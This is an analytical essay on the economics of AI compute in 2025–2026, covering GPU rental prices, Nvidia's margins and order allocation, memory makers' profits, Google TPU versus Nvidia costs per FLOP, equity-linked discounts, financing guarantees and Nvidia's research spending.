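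Two reports agree that rents have risen but differ on how much, although both cite the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the data company Ornn Data. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports increases since January of 160% for Nvidia's H200, 120% for its B200 and 35% for the H100. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) gives increases of 143%, 111% and 54%, with 9% for the six-year-old A100. The Russian report may have confused two measures, because Asianet Newsable gives 9% and 143% as the ends of a range comparing rents with what they would have been under steady depreciation.

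According to the Russian report, H100 and B200 rents fell in the first quarter of 2026 to about 23% below their January level and began to recover only in the spring, which doesn't fit well with a shortage. Yet Chiam and colleagues wrote in March that on-demand prices were still rising and that every neocloud they had asked for a small cluster was full. The indexes may cover different deals, since most compute is on long contracts and the short-term market is thin. But if rents really fell by nearly a quarter, compute was less scarce that winter than chip sellers suggested, and a lower price might have brought in some extra buyers.

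Demand seems to have outgrown a rising supply of chips. Nvidia's revenue grew 20% between its July and October quarters, according to Tom's Hardware, while rents on old chips remained high and B200 rents kept rising. The revenue growth matters because high rents alone can't rule out that Nvidia was restricting output, since withholding chips would also raise rents.

Rental prices also suggest that cloud companies were collecting the extra profit from scarcity. Dylan Patel puts the full cost of owning and running an H100 at $1.40 an hour over five years. At that cost, the gross margin works out to 30% for a cloud that charges $2 an hour and 49% for one that charges $2.74. He knew of AI labs that had signed two- to three-year deals for H100s at up to $2.40 an hour. Nvidia sold those chips years ago, so it gets none of the increase in rental prices unless it has a separate agreement to share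 in it.

### Allocation by date

Nvidia's Huang told Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that there was a shortage of GPUs, and Kress said in November that demand still exceeded supply. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia raised its forecast for revenue growth in fiscal 2028, which begins in early 2027, from about 70% to 75%. Nvidia attributed the increase to stronger demand and to additional manufacturing capacity that it expected to secure, which it wouldn't need if it had idle capacity.

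Huang said that Nvidia fills purchase orders first in, first out. Customers also share forecasts, but they have no place in line until they submit a purchase order. If a customer's data center isn't ready, or some other component is missing, Nvidia may serve another customer first so that the chips don't sit idle. Huang also said that Nvidia never sells to the highest bidder and doesn't raise a price it has quoted, even if demand "goes through the roof", because customers need to be able to rely on it.

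Huang had reason to present this as neutral, because his interviewer suggested that Nvidia deliberately spreads scarce chips among smaller clouds. Huang rejected that, though he also said that CoreWeave, a large neocloud, wouldn't exist without Nvidia's support. An exception for readiness leaves Nvidia some discretion, and outsiders can't check how Nvidia uses it. Nvidia may also have self-interested reasons to keep prices steady, since auctioning chips in a shortage would give its largest customers another reason to design their own and would probably attract regulators.

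If the account is roughly accurate, though, Nvidia was charging less than the market would have paid, which is the opposite of what a seller does when it restricts output to keep its price up. Nvidia can have a 75% gross margin and still be underpricing, because a price far above production cost can still be low enough to leave buyers queuing. Cutting the price further would have made the queue longer. Buyers would have ordered earlier, and probably more than they needed, because a place in line would have been worth more.

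### Who would have kept the difference

A hyperscaler that buys chips for its own models would have kept the saving from a lower Nvidia price. For a laboratory that rents, any saving would have depended on its contract. Dylan Patel says CoreWeave has more than 98% of its compute on contracts longer than three years, so it can't raise the price of that capacity when the market tightens. Developers that signed early therefore keep the old rate. The rate for new capacity depends on what other customers would pay, however little the cloud provider paid for its GPUs.

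Nebius, another neocloud, gives a recent example. From 1 October 2026 it raised on-demand prices by 17% for the H100, to $4.50 an hour, and by 21% for Nvidia's newer B300, to $9.50, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. Some of this may reflect dearer memory, since Nebius also raised its charge for one type of server memory by 41%. But the H100 is an old product whose cost Nebius had largely settled when it bought the chips. (Later readings are higher still: EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the B300 at $10.85 in late November, though as an "implied" price, which may not match what customers pay.)

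Nvidia's revenue-sharing deals with neoclouds let it recover some of this without raising the price of a GPU.

Memory makers have profited more from the shortage than cloud providers have. Micron's gross margin was 87% in the quarter that ended on 3 September 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory*. That works out to a price of 7.7 times the direct cost, nearly twice Nvidia's markup. Micron's operating margin rose from 32.3% to 80.7% in a year, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Micron posts record earnings, signals upside for Samsung, SK hynix*. Micron doesn't keep four-fifths of its revenue as operating profit in ordinary years, so most of the increase is scarcity rent.

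Micron's unit that sells memory to cloud companies had an operating margin of 76%, lower than the 88% in its phone and PC business. Long contracts probably explain the gap, because they keep HBM prices from adjusting as fast as ordinary memory prices. HBM buyers are losing this protection. Micron has contracted most of its 2027 HBM supply at sharply higher prices and expects the difference in profitability between HBM and ordinary memory to shrink, according to 박 (2026), in the Korean news report *마이크론, 4분기 매출 73조…1년 새 4.8배 '사상 최대'*.

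Nvidia is already losing some of its margin to these suppliers, so the expected fall to 71% or 72% in the January quarter doesn't make compute any cheaper for developers.

Nvidia plans to pass on some of the cost. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia will introduce new prices in fiscal 2028 and expects its gross margin to recover to 72% to 73%, though it hasn't said which products will cost more or by how much. If Nvidia's costs stopped rising, it could raise its margin from 71.5% to 72.5% with a price increase of less than 4%. If costs rose another 10%, it would need an increase of about 14% (own calculation). Developers would then be paying the memory makers' economic rent plus Nvidia's markup.

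### The other buyers

Frontier developers would have had to compete with other buyers for any chips that a lower price made affordable. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If xAI and the frontier labs inside Google and Meta are included, the share is probably still less than half. These estimates are tentative, especially for Google and Meta, which don't say how they divide their chips between frontier models and other uses. Much of the remaining compute probably runs recommendation systems, open models and the products of smaller developers.

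A general price cut leaves all of these buyers with more to spend. If the number of chips stays the same, they bid rents back up, and the frontier labs get more compute only if they outbid the others.

Frontier labs can often get more chips even when world supply is fixed, by taking a larger share of it. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic hold 17.5% of the supply and want a third more. They would have to take about 7% of what everyone else uses. Something like this is already happening. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent a whole data center from xAI, with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of another, for up to $15 billion a year. The deal gave Anthropic a large amount of compute without adding to world supply. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, while the world's total tripled in 2025.

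A chip shortage limits the industry as a whole more than its richest members, who can outbid other buyers. Epoch AI calculates that if two developers with a combined 20% of the world's compute quadrupled theirs every year while the total tripled, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% in five. They would then have few buyers left to outbid, and their growth would depend on how fast suppliers could make chips.

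Some buyers also can't finance all the chips they want during a shortage. Kress wrote in November 2026 that many neoclouds and frontier labs were growing faster than their balance sheets and credit could support, according to IT Masters Mag's *Nvidia Q3 2027*. A lower price would help them place orders they can't finance today, but those orders would join the same queue. Any chips they received would leave fewer for other buyers, or fewer for themselves later.

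### Did Nvidia order too little, too late?

All this explains why a price cut in, say, mid-2026 wouldn't have produced many more chips that year. But if prices had been lower since 2023, buyers would have wanted more chips for three years, and suppliers might have built more factories to make them.

Nvidia's defence is that it did get suppliers to expand. Its commitments to buy components and capacity rose from $119 billion in spring 2026 to $279 billion in summer and $390 billion in autumn. About half of the autumn total, $203 billion, falls in fiscal 2028. If all $203 billion went into products that Nvidia sold that year at a 72.5% gross margin, it would support about $740 billion of revenue, 1.6 times the October quarter's annualised revenue (own calculation). Kress also said that Nvidia might prepay suppliers or give them other financial help to expand faster.

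Some of the agreements clearly add capacity. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* lists nearly $3 billion of agreements with Amkor and billions in further investment at SPIL, which both package chips. Kinsus, which makes the substrates that chips sit on, is to expand its capacity for Nvidia to more than 3.5 times its present level.

But the $390 billion total overstates the expansion. Nvidia attributes most of the latest increase to long-term memory contracts, and a contract signed at a higher price commits more money for the same number of chips. Such a contract may also give Nvidia memory that a rival would otherwise have bought. Micron expects the industry's shipments of DRAM, the type of memory used in HBM, to grow by a little over 20%. Nvidia's forecast of 75% revenue growth therefore depends on higher prices, more revenue per unit of memory, or a larger share of the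 world's memory.

The case against Nvidia starts from the table of invented figures, in which a monopolist builds capacity for three million chips and a competitive industry builds capacity for six million. Chiam and colleagues point out that TSMC's capital spending passed its previous peak only in 2025, although the AI buildout began in late 2022. The argument is that several sellers competing on price would have placed much larger orders with TSMC in 2023, and TSMC would have built the cleanroom space it now lacks. Huang also told his interviewer that he considers it good for an industry when demand exceeds supply. He was comparing this with a glut, but a firm with that preference would rather build too little than too much.

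This argument has a weakness: it assumes competitors would have risked ordering the chips. A chip company has to reserve capacity before it knows what demand will be. If a chip sells for $40,000 and costs $10,000 to make, the company loses $30,000 of profit on each missed sale but only $10,000 on each unsold chip. The textbook solution to this tradeoff, known as the newsvendor problem, is to order enough to cover demand with a probability equal to the gross margin, which is 75% here. At a price of $20,000, the margin falls to 50%, so the company orders less and has only a 50% chance of covering demand.

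Suppose demand could be anywhere from half to one and a half times the numbers in the table, with every outcome equally likely. The company would order 3.75 million chips at a price of $40,000 and five million at $20,000. The order is still larger at the lower price, but by a third instead of the two-thirds in the table. At $10,000, with no margin, the company would order only the three million it was sure to sell, fewer than the monopolist orders. This assumes that the price stays fixed and leftover chips are worthless. Competitive firms that could raise prices in a good year would order more. So a moderately lower margin would probably have led to more capacity, but a very low one might not have.

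Dylan Patel says that Nvidia placed non-cancellable orders for N3 wafers well before its rivals Google and Amazon committed to theirs, and that some of the rivals' chip projects ran late. He also says that suppliers kept telling SemiAnalysis its demand forecasts were too high. Google and Amazon ordered later even though they had plenty of money and stood to gain cheap chips, which makes it harder to believe that a more competitive industry would have been much bolder in 2023. But this is one analyst's reconstruction of one episode, and both companies were mostly planning for a small number of users, including themselves. Independent chip sellers competing for customers might have behaved differently.

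Fixed supply fits the evidence for 2026 much better than restricted output does. It probably also fits 2025, when Huang said in Nvidia's quarterly results that "cloud GPUs are sold out" (Nvidia, 2025). Packaging did limit supply in 2023 and 2024, but it is unclear how much of that limit Nvidia could have removed by ordering earlier.

Much of this could be settled with Nvidia's and TSMC's order records. The case that Nvidia restricted output would be strong if it turned down capacity that TSMC or the memory makers offered in 2023 or 2024 while customers were waiting, and mostly wrong if it asked for more than it got. A dated list of unfilled orders, with the prices quoted, would show how long the queue was and whether it ever disappeared, for instance when rents fell in early 2026.

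The new prices in fiscal 2028 will provide a test that doesn't require private records. If supply is fixed, shipments should stay as high as wafer and memory deliveries allow after a price increase, and cloud providers and other buyers should keep less of the gain. If Nvidia instead ships fewer chips than its suppliers could support, the price is holding output down. Nvidia doesn't report how many accelerators it sells, so analysts would have to estimate shipments from wafer and memory orders. Demand may also grow so fast that buyers still have to queue after the increase.

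## What have rival chips and discounts done to the price?

A developer that can run its models on chips other than Nvidia's can pay less by switching, or by using the threat of switching to get better terms from Nvidia. Google's TPU is the best-documented alternative. Google used it mainly for its own work until 2025, when it began selling and renting large numbers of its seventh-generation chips, called TPUv7 or Ironwood, to other developers.

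### What a TPU costs

In November 2025, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimated that a TPUv7 costs Google about 44% less to own and run than a GPU in Nvidia's GB200 system. For a developer that rents TPUs from Google, they estimated a saving of up to about 30% against GB200 and about 41% against GB300, a later version with more memory. At the 30% saving, Google passes on about 30 of the 44 cents it saves per dollar of GB200 cost and keeps about 14.

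They also estimated that Anthropic pays Google $1.60 per TPU-hour. Combined with the percentages, this implies hourly costs of about $2.29 for GB200, $2.71 for GB300 and $1.28 for a TPU that Google uses itself.

Anthropic's deal for a million TPUs allows a rough check. Patel and colleagues valued the 400,000 that Anthropic is buying at about $10 billion in finished racks, or $25,000 each, and the rental contract for the other 600,000 at $42 billion, or $70,000 each. At $1.60 an hour, $70,000 rents a TPU for almost exactly five years, a plausible length for such a contract. The computing hardware in Bernstein's GB200 rack costs about $47,000 per GPU, so on these figures a TPU costs 47% less to buy, though the two prices may not cover the same network equipment.

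### The cost of 10^26 FLOP

Patel and colleagues' best-known figure is that a useful training operation costs Anthropic about 52% less on TPUs than on GB300s. Only part of that saving comes from the hourly cost, and the rest comes from differences in peak speed and utilization.

*TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead*, a later SemiAnalysis report (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026), lists Google's largest TPUv7 system as having 9,216 linked chips and a combined peak of 42.5 × 10^18 operations per second in an eight-bit format. That is 4.61 × 10^15 per chip. For the 52% figure to hold, a GB300's peak must be about 1.08 times as high, or 5.0 × 10^15.

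Bernstein's 720 petaFLOPS for a GB200 rack works out to 10 petaFLOPS per GPU, twice as much. Nvidia's highest advertised speeds assume that the chip can skip half of the multiplications because they involve zeros, which ordinary training doesn't allow. This almost certainly explains the factor of two. Using the higher peak for GB300 would shrink the TPU's 52% advantage to about 4%.

With the lower peak, the cost-per-FLOP formula gives

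TPUv7: $1.60 ÷ (4.61 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 3,600) = $24 million per 10^26 FLOP

GB300: $2.71 ÷ (5.0 × 10^15 × 0.30 × 3,600) = $50 million per 10^26 FLOP

The TPU is 52% cheaper, as claimed, if it runs at 40% utilization and the GB300 runs at 30%. This table shows what 10^26 FLOP costs at other utilization levels, using the same hourly costs and peak performance (own calculation; the GB200 has the same assumed peak as the GB300).

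| Chip | Cost per hour | 20% utilization | 30% utilization | 40% utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPUv7, used by Google | $1.28 | $39 million | $26 million | $19 million |
| TPUv7, rented by Anthropic | $1.60 | $48 million | $32 million | $24 million |
| GB200 | $2.29 | $64 million | $42 million | $32 million |
| GB300 | $2.71 | $75 million | $50 million | $38 million |

At equal utilization, the rented TPU is 36% cheaper than GB300. Comparing it with GB300 also makes the TPU look better. On these figures, GB300 costs 18% more per hour than GB200 but is no faster at eight-bit arithmetic, and its extra memory mostly helps with running models. Compared with GB200, the TPU is 43% cheaper with SemiAnalysis's utilization figures and 24% cheaper at equal utilization. In a 16-bit format, both companies' chips run at about half the speed, so every cost in the table doubles and the percentages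 stay the same.

SemiAnalysis expects higher utilization on TPUs for several reasons. Nvidia and AMD base their advertised speeds on the highest clock rate a chip can reach, which it can't draw enough power to sustain. Even in tests designed to favour the chips, Nvidia's Hopper generation reached about 80% of its advertised peak, Blackwell 70–80%, and AMD's MI300 series only 50–70%. Google had less reason to inflate its numbers while it was the main user of its own chips. Anthropic also employs former Google compiler engineers, who know how to make programs run fast on TPUs.

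But 30% is a rule of thumb, and 40% is what SemiAnalysis believes Anthropic can achieve. Neither was measured in a training run. A developer that reached only 19% utilization on a TPU would pay the same per operation as on a GB300 at 30%. The costs also come from a model that one firm built and sells to investors and chip buyers. They are useful as a careful outside estimate, but nobody has confirmed them as actual prices.

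A developer that needs chips at short notice pays far more than any figure in the table. At Nebius's October 2026 rate of $9.50 an hour for a B300, 10^26 FLOP would cost about $176 million at 30% utilization, assuming the B300 has the same peak performance as the GB300. Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that Kress said in November that B300 rental rates had risen more than 60% since the chip's introduction, and that customers renewing contracts for Hopper chips had agreed to pay up to twice their old rate. A developer that signed a long contract in 2025 may therefore have saved more from the contract than from its choice of chip.

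### What the inference tests measured

In September 2026, Ibarra and colleagues published the first independent measurements of TPUv7, which covered inference. They ran Qwen3.5, an open model with 397 billion parameters, on TPUs and on Nvidia's B200 and B300. All the chips ran the model in an eight-bit format, with prompts of about 8,000 tokens (pieces of words) and answers of about 1,000.

At 100 tokens per second for each user, a million tokens cost $0.181 on the TPU, 19% less than on B200 ($0.222) and 34% less than on B300 ($0.276). At 20 tokens per second, where each chip serves many users at once, the TPU produced 50% more tokens per dollar than B200 and 96% more than B300. But TPU users waited an average of 5.4 seconds for an answer to begin, compared with 3.8 on B200 and 2.4 on B300.

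Most of this advantage comes from price. The TPU was slower than the Nvidia chips in most settings and at best about 5% faster. The hourly costs calculated from the results are $1.21 for a TPU bought by a large company, $1.73 for a B200 and $2.26 for a B300. Ibarra and colleagues put Google's own cost at $1.03, about a fifth less than the $1.28 implied by the November 2025 report. As before, they modelled these costs, and only the speeds are measurements.

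Nvidia's chips are better value in several settings. B200 was cheaper when the typical response took about 30 seconds. Nvidia's chips also keep their lead when they run the model in a four-bit format, which TPUv7 doesn't support in hardware, though this makes the model's answers somewhat worse. GB300 racks can also use disaggregated serving, in which some chips process the prompts and others generate the answers. With that technique, GB300 gave about 30% more performance per dollar at medium response times than TPUs without it, even when the comparison used Google's low internal cost for the TPU. Google uses the technique for its own models but hasn't finished a version for customers.

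Google engineers had also spent hundreds of hours preparing the software for this one model, so a customer with a different model might not get the same speed.

We can't determine training costs from these results. To generate each token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory, so memory speed is often the limit and much of the arithmetic hardware sits idle. Training processes many tokens at once and depends more on arithmetic speed. It also uses thousands of chips that must stay synchronized, so network speed and breakdowns matter much more than in a test on a small group of chips. Google trained Gemini 3 entirely on TPUs, which shows that they can handle this, but it hasn't published the cost.

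### Trainium and AMD

There is much less public evidence on Amazon's Trainium than on Google's TPU. In April 2026, Jensen Huang complained to Dwarkesh Patel that neither company would put its chips through SemiAnalysis's public inference benchmark. He also disputed the 40% saving that Amazon claims for Trainium and challenged the company to demonstrate it. The September results partly address his complaint for the TPU but don't include Trainium, so the 40% saving is still only Amazon's claim.

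Anthropic's spending commitments suggest that it finds Amazon's Trainium chips worth using. It has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by 2036, nearly as much as the $111.1 billion it has promised Google, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. But Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, so Anthropic may be willing to pay more for Amazon's chips than it would pay another supplier.

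Like Nvidia, AMD sells GPUs to anyone, but its advertised speeds may overstate what a developer gets. If its chips sustain about 55% of their advertised speed in favourable tests and Nvidia's sustain 75%, AMD would have to charge about 27% less for the same advertised speed to match Nvidia's cost per useful operation (own calculation, assuming that training slows both chips in the same proportion). SemiAnalysis tested the MI300 series, and AMD's newer chips may do better.

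### Did OpenAI get 30% off?

Patel and colleagues also claimed that OpenAI had saved about 30% on all its Nvidia chips before installing any TPUs, because it could threaten to buy them. The Decoder's *The mere existence of Google TPUs reportedly saved OpenAI 30%* described this as a negotiated discount, which is more specific than the original claim. SemiAnalysis argued that Nvidia was investing in its customers instead of cutting prices, since a price cut would lower its gross margin and alarm its shareholders.

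The 30% probably comes from counting Nvidia's investment in OpenAI as a discount. In September 2025, the two companies announced a plan for at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as the data centers opened, or $10 billion per gigawatt. If OpenAI spent $35 billion per gigawatt on Nvidia's products, the investment would be worth 29% of its bill. But by April 2026, the reported investment was at most $30 billion, which is about 9% of the bill for the same 10 gigawatts (own calculation).

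Whether even 9% counts as a saving depends on what Nvidia got in return. If it pays $10 billion for OpenAI shares worth $10 billion, OpenAI still pays full price for its chips and its existing owners give up part of the company, so the cost of a FLOP is unchanged. If the shares are worth only $6 billion, the other $4 billion is in effect a discount. An investment at a fair price doesn't make compute cheaper, but it lets a developer that can't raise the money elsewhere buy more of it. Huang said that OpenAI and Anthropic needed more than venture capital firms could have provided.

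Paying with shares in a fast-growing developer can also turn out to be expensive. Nvidia's stakes in other companies were worth $109.7 billion on 25 October 2026, according to Asianet Newsable (2026), slightly more than its data-center revenue for the quarter. Part of that is growth that earlier owners gave up when their companies sold shares to Nvidia to raise money for compute.

A secret discount for one customer could go unnoticed in Nvidia's accounts. Kress expects AI labs to account for about a quarter of Nvidia's business next year, according to Fortune (2026). A 30% discount on a tenth of Nvidia's sales would lower a 75% gross margin only to 74.2%, and the same discount on a quarter of sales would lower it to 73.0% (arithmetic). Nvidia's margin has changed by that much for other reasons.

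AMD has offered something closer to a real price cut. In October 2025, it gave OpenAI warrants to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. OpenAI receives them in stages as it installs up to 6 gigawatts of AMD chips, provided AMD's share price also reaches certain targets. At an illustrative $200 a share, the full set would be worth $32 billion, or $5.3 billion per gigawatt. OpenAI pays almost nothing for these shares, so they lower the cost of its compute at the expense of AMD's other shareholders. US accounting rules likewise require a company to subtract from its revenue the value of shares it gives to a customer, but not the money it pays for a customer's shares at a fair price.

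The warrants don't help OpenAI pay for the chips, because it receives them only after buying the chips. AMD made the opposite arrangement with Anthropic, agreeing to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock and to supply more than $20 billion of computing capacity, according to CNA. The investment gives Anthropic cash, but it amounts to a discount on the computing capacity only if AMD pays more for the shares than they are worth.

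### Guarantees and shared rent

Nvidia also helps its customers borrow, though Kress said in August 2026, "We're not making loans." Lenders usually won't finance a neocloud's data center until one large customer has committed to most of it. In its revenue-sharing deals, Nvidia promises to pay for part of the capacity if nobody else rents it, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS, IREN Stocks Jump Overnight On Nvidia’s Blowout Q2*.

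NDTV Profit's *Explained* reports that Firmus, one of the first partners, plans to install up to 170,000 Nvidia accelerators in Indonesia under such an agreement, and that Sharon AI, another of the first partners, plans to install up to 40,000. In October 2026, The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* compared Nvidia's role to a central bank's.

Nvidia's guarantees for OpenAI's Ohio campus cover nine buildings, and each takes effect only when its building is ready for use, according to ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías* (2026). Nvidia's exposure grows toward the $105 billion maximum as buildings open, and shrinks as OpenAI pays its rent. Nvidia would owe a large payment only after OpenAI defaulted, the time allowed for fixing the default ran out, and Nvidia checked the claim, according to *Who Pays First* (Perera, 2026).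 By November 2026, Nvidia had paid nothing under its guarantees, though it had prepaid the campus's developer, SB Energy, $1.5 billion for shares.

Such a guarantee lowers the cost of compute by lowering the borrower's interest rate. If the rate falls from 10% to 7%, the yearly payment falls by about 7.5% on chips paid off over five years and by about 20% on a building paid off over 20 years (own calculation, with equal yearly payments). Guarantees are therefore worth the most for long-lived assets, and Kress has named land, power and building shells as priorities for future financing. Nvidia's share of the rent could cancel out a neocloud's 7.5% saving on chip payments.

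More importantly, a guarantee changes who can buy chips, because it lets a data center get financing that lenders would otherwise have refused. In a chip shortage, though, that data center's chips come out of other customers' supply.

Nvidia's support may also keep rival chips out. Patel and colleagues wrote that neoclouds with Nvidia as an investor have a strong incentive not to install TPUs, AMD GPUs or other companies' network switches. Daniel Newman, who runs the research firm Futurum, called neoclouds Nvidia's "biggest sustained bet" on building large customers that won't turn to custom chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Signals AI Financing Flywheel Will Continue, But ‘Disciplined’*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash* covered a report that Nvidia told cloud providers they could lease its GPUs only to customers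 it had approved, along with Nvidia's denial that it had paused the program. If such conditions are common, Nvidia's support lowers a neocloud's interest costs, but the neocloud's customers lose the chance to rent cheaper chips.

Nvidia's competitors also support their customers financially. Google promised to cover the data-center rent of Fluidstack, a neocloud that runs TPUs, if Fluidstack couldn't pay. Amazon and Google have invested tens of billions of dollars in Anthropic, which buys computing capacity from both, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Huang told Patel that Anthropic uses its investors' chips because of these early investments. He has a reason to prefer this explanation to the possibility that TPUs are cheaper, but both may be true.

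### Who else takes a margin

Huang also argued to Patel that custom chips save little money, because the margin on them is about 65%, compared with about 70% for Nvidia's chips.

On his figures, a chip that costs $10,000 to make would sell for $33,300 with Nvidia's margin and $28,600 with a custom supplier's, a saving of 14%. But he rounded Nvidia's gross margin down to 70%. It was 75% at the time, which makes Nvidia's price $40,000 and the saving 29%.

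The two margins also cover different parts of the system. Nvidia earns its margin on nearly everything in the rack. Google buys the TPU through Broadcom, which helps design it and takes a large margin on the silicon, but Google can buy many of the other parts much closer to cost. If a system cost $100 to make, with $60 for the accelerators and $40 for everything else, Nvidia would charge $400 at a 75% margin on all of it. A company that paid a 65% margin on the accelerators and 10% on the rest would spend $216, or 46% less. If the margin on the accelerators were 50%, as Bernstein assumes for custom chips, it would spend $164, or 59% less (own calculation with an invented split of the costs).

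Huang's 65% is therefore compatible with a large saving on hardware, but it doesn't fully explain SemiAnalysis's 44%, because that figure includes power and buildings. If servers make up 60% of the yearly cost, as in Epoch AI's model, a 46% saving on them lowers the total by 28%, and a 59% saving lowers it by 35%. The rest would have to come from hardware that costs less to make or needs less power and space. Google does connect its chips directly to one another, which requires fewer switches than Nvidia's design.

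Google makes a margin of its own of 20% on the TPUs it rents to Anthropic, or $0.32 of the $1.60 an hour, on the November 2025 figures. SemiAnalysis thought this was more profitable than almost all the large GPU rental deals it had seen, and that Anthropic was getting an unusually good price as an important early customer. Other customers presumably pay more.

Google can win customers from Nvidia by charging somewhat less than they pay now, so it doesn't need to sell compute at cost. When GPU rents go up, it can raise its prices too. Rivals would need enough spare chips to take customers from each other as well as from Nvidia before they could compete away most of the margin. They didn't have enough in 2026 because they all depend on the same scarce wafers and memory.

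A company that makes its own chips also has to pay to design them. A $1 billion design (an invented figure) would add $1,000 to the cost of each chip if the company made a million of them, and $20,000 if it made 50,000. The $20,000 is 80% of the $25,000 that Anthropic pays for a TPU in a finished rack. The company also risks the chip arriving late or not working well enough to use. Huang pointed out that companies have cancelled many such projects, and Patel and colleagues describe Microsoft's as struggling.

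### The cost of moving the software

Most AI researchers write their programs in PyTorch, a software framework that works best with CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. For years Google treated PyTorch as secondary on TPUs and put its effort into its own framework, JAX. Some teams at Meta used PyTorch on TPUs between 2020 and 2023, but the experience was poor, and Meta cancelled the contracts. Google has since built a version of PyTorch that treats the TPU as an ordinary device. In September 2026 it was still in private testing, with a public release planned for October. Patel and colleagues noted that Google had kept its compiler and its software for the largest training runs closed, so an outside engineer couldn't easily tell why a program was slow.

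Some models also run inefficiently on TPUs. TPUv7 multiplies numbers in blocks of 256 by 256 and fills any unused space in a block with zeros. Attention, the part of a model that relates each token to the others, often works with rows of 128 numbers or fewer. Ibarra and colleagues calculate that rows of 128 limit a TPU to half its peak speed on those multiplications, and that rows of 64, which OpenAI's open model gpt-oss uses, limit it to a quarter. GPUs use smaller blocks and lose much less speed. Attention is only part of a model's work, but a developer that designed its model for GPUs could lose much of the TPU's price advantage to this inefficiency unless it changed the model.

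The cost of switching is mostly one-time, so it matters less to a large developer. If moving to TPUs costs $100 million in engineering and delays, a developer that saves 36% recovers that cost once it has shifted work that would have cost $278 million on GB300 (own calculation). Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. A laboratory with a compute budget of $50 million would never recover the $100 million, so it has to pay whatever GPUs cost.

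Anthropic has built software that distributes its work among Trainium, TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. It told investors that this reduces its costs and its dependence on any one supplier, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. Being able to move work gives a developer bargaining power mainly before it signs a contract. According to CNA, about 80% of the $518 billion or more that Anthropic expected to spend with six partners is non-cancelable or due regardless of use, so Anthropic can't threaten to take that business elsewhere.

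### Nvidia's own price

Rival chips and discounts have not visibly lowered what Nvidia charges. Its gross margin was 73.4% in the quarter before SemiAnalysis reported on the TPU and 74.8% a year later. Nvidia expects the margin to fall next because components are getting more expensive. Rival chips have lowered costs for the few developers that use them, while GPU rental prices have risen for everyone else.

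Companies with alternatives are still buying from Nvidia. Nvidia (2026) told investors in August that Amazon, which designs Trainium, is installing another two million Nvidia GPUs by mid-2028. Huang says that most of the Nvidia chips at Amazon serve outside customers, who may not want to rewrite their software. Anthropic has less reason to avoid TPUs than anyone outside Google, yet in 2026 it signed agreements for up to $120.5 billion of Nvidia-based capacity from SpaceX, the parent of xAI. It probably would not have done so if it could have had as many TPUs as it wanted at $1.60 an hour. The TPU's low price applies to a limited number of chips, and a developer that needs more has to pay for GPUs.

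Nvidia can also respond with a better chip instead of a lower price. By Bernstein's figures, a Vera Rubin data center costs about 36% less per unit of peak speed than a GB200 one. If the hourly cost per unit of peak speed falls by the same share and utilization stays at 30%, 10^26 FLOP would cost about $27 million on Rubin, compared with $42 million on GB200 and an estimated $24 million on a TPUv7 at 40% utilization (own calculation). According to The Decoder, SemiAnalysis warned that if Nvidia delivers what it has promised, Rubin could become cheaper than Google's next TPU even for Google's own work. Google has responded with the TPU 8t, its first TPU designed only for training.

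## Do high margins pay for faster chips?

The best defence of Nvidia's margin is that it pays for research, a new generation of chips every year, and the large orders that persuade suppliers to expand. Vera Rubin supports this defence, because if a new generation cuts the cost of a FLOP by about a third, developers may do better with an expensive supplier that improves quickly than with a cheap one that improves slowly. On this view, a lower margin since 2023 would have made compute cheaper at first and more expensive later.

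Nvidia needs both the cash to pay for research and an incentive to spend it on research rather than something else. Its accounts are good evidence of how much cash it has, but poor evidence of how strong that incentive is.

### Where the money goes

Nvidia earned $77.5 billion in operating income in the October 2026 quarter, more than eight times its operating expenses of $9.2 billion, which cover research, sales and administration. A year earlier, research and development made up $4.7 billion of the $5.8 billion in operating expenses, or 81%, according to Nvidia's quarterly report. At the same proportion, research and development would have cost about $7.4 billion in the October 2026 quarter, about a tenth of operating income (own calculation).

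Shareholders received much more than that. Nvidia spent $28.1 billion on share buybacks and dividends during the quarter, three times its operating expenses, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026). Its board had authorised another $227.3 billion of buybacks. Nvidia doesn't have to spend that amount, but it would cover six years of operating expenses at the October quarter's rate.

Nvidia's research spending has grown more slowly than its sales, falling from 9.7% of revenue in the October 2024 quarter to 8.3% a year later. Over the following year, quarterly gross profit rose by about $45 billion and quarterly operating expenses rose by $3.3 billion, which works out to about seven cents for research, sales and administration combined from each additional dollar of gross profit. Spending is now growing faster. Nvidia expects operating expenses of about $11 billion in the January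 quarter, which is a week longer than usual, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVIDIA Revenue Doubles in Q3 FY27 Driven by Robust AI Business Gains* (2026).

Nvidia could therefore have paid for the same research at any gross margin above the 24% break-even point. With a 50% margin and the October quarter's sales volume, it could have tripled its operating expenses without making a loss.

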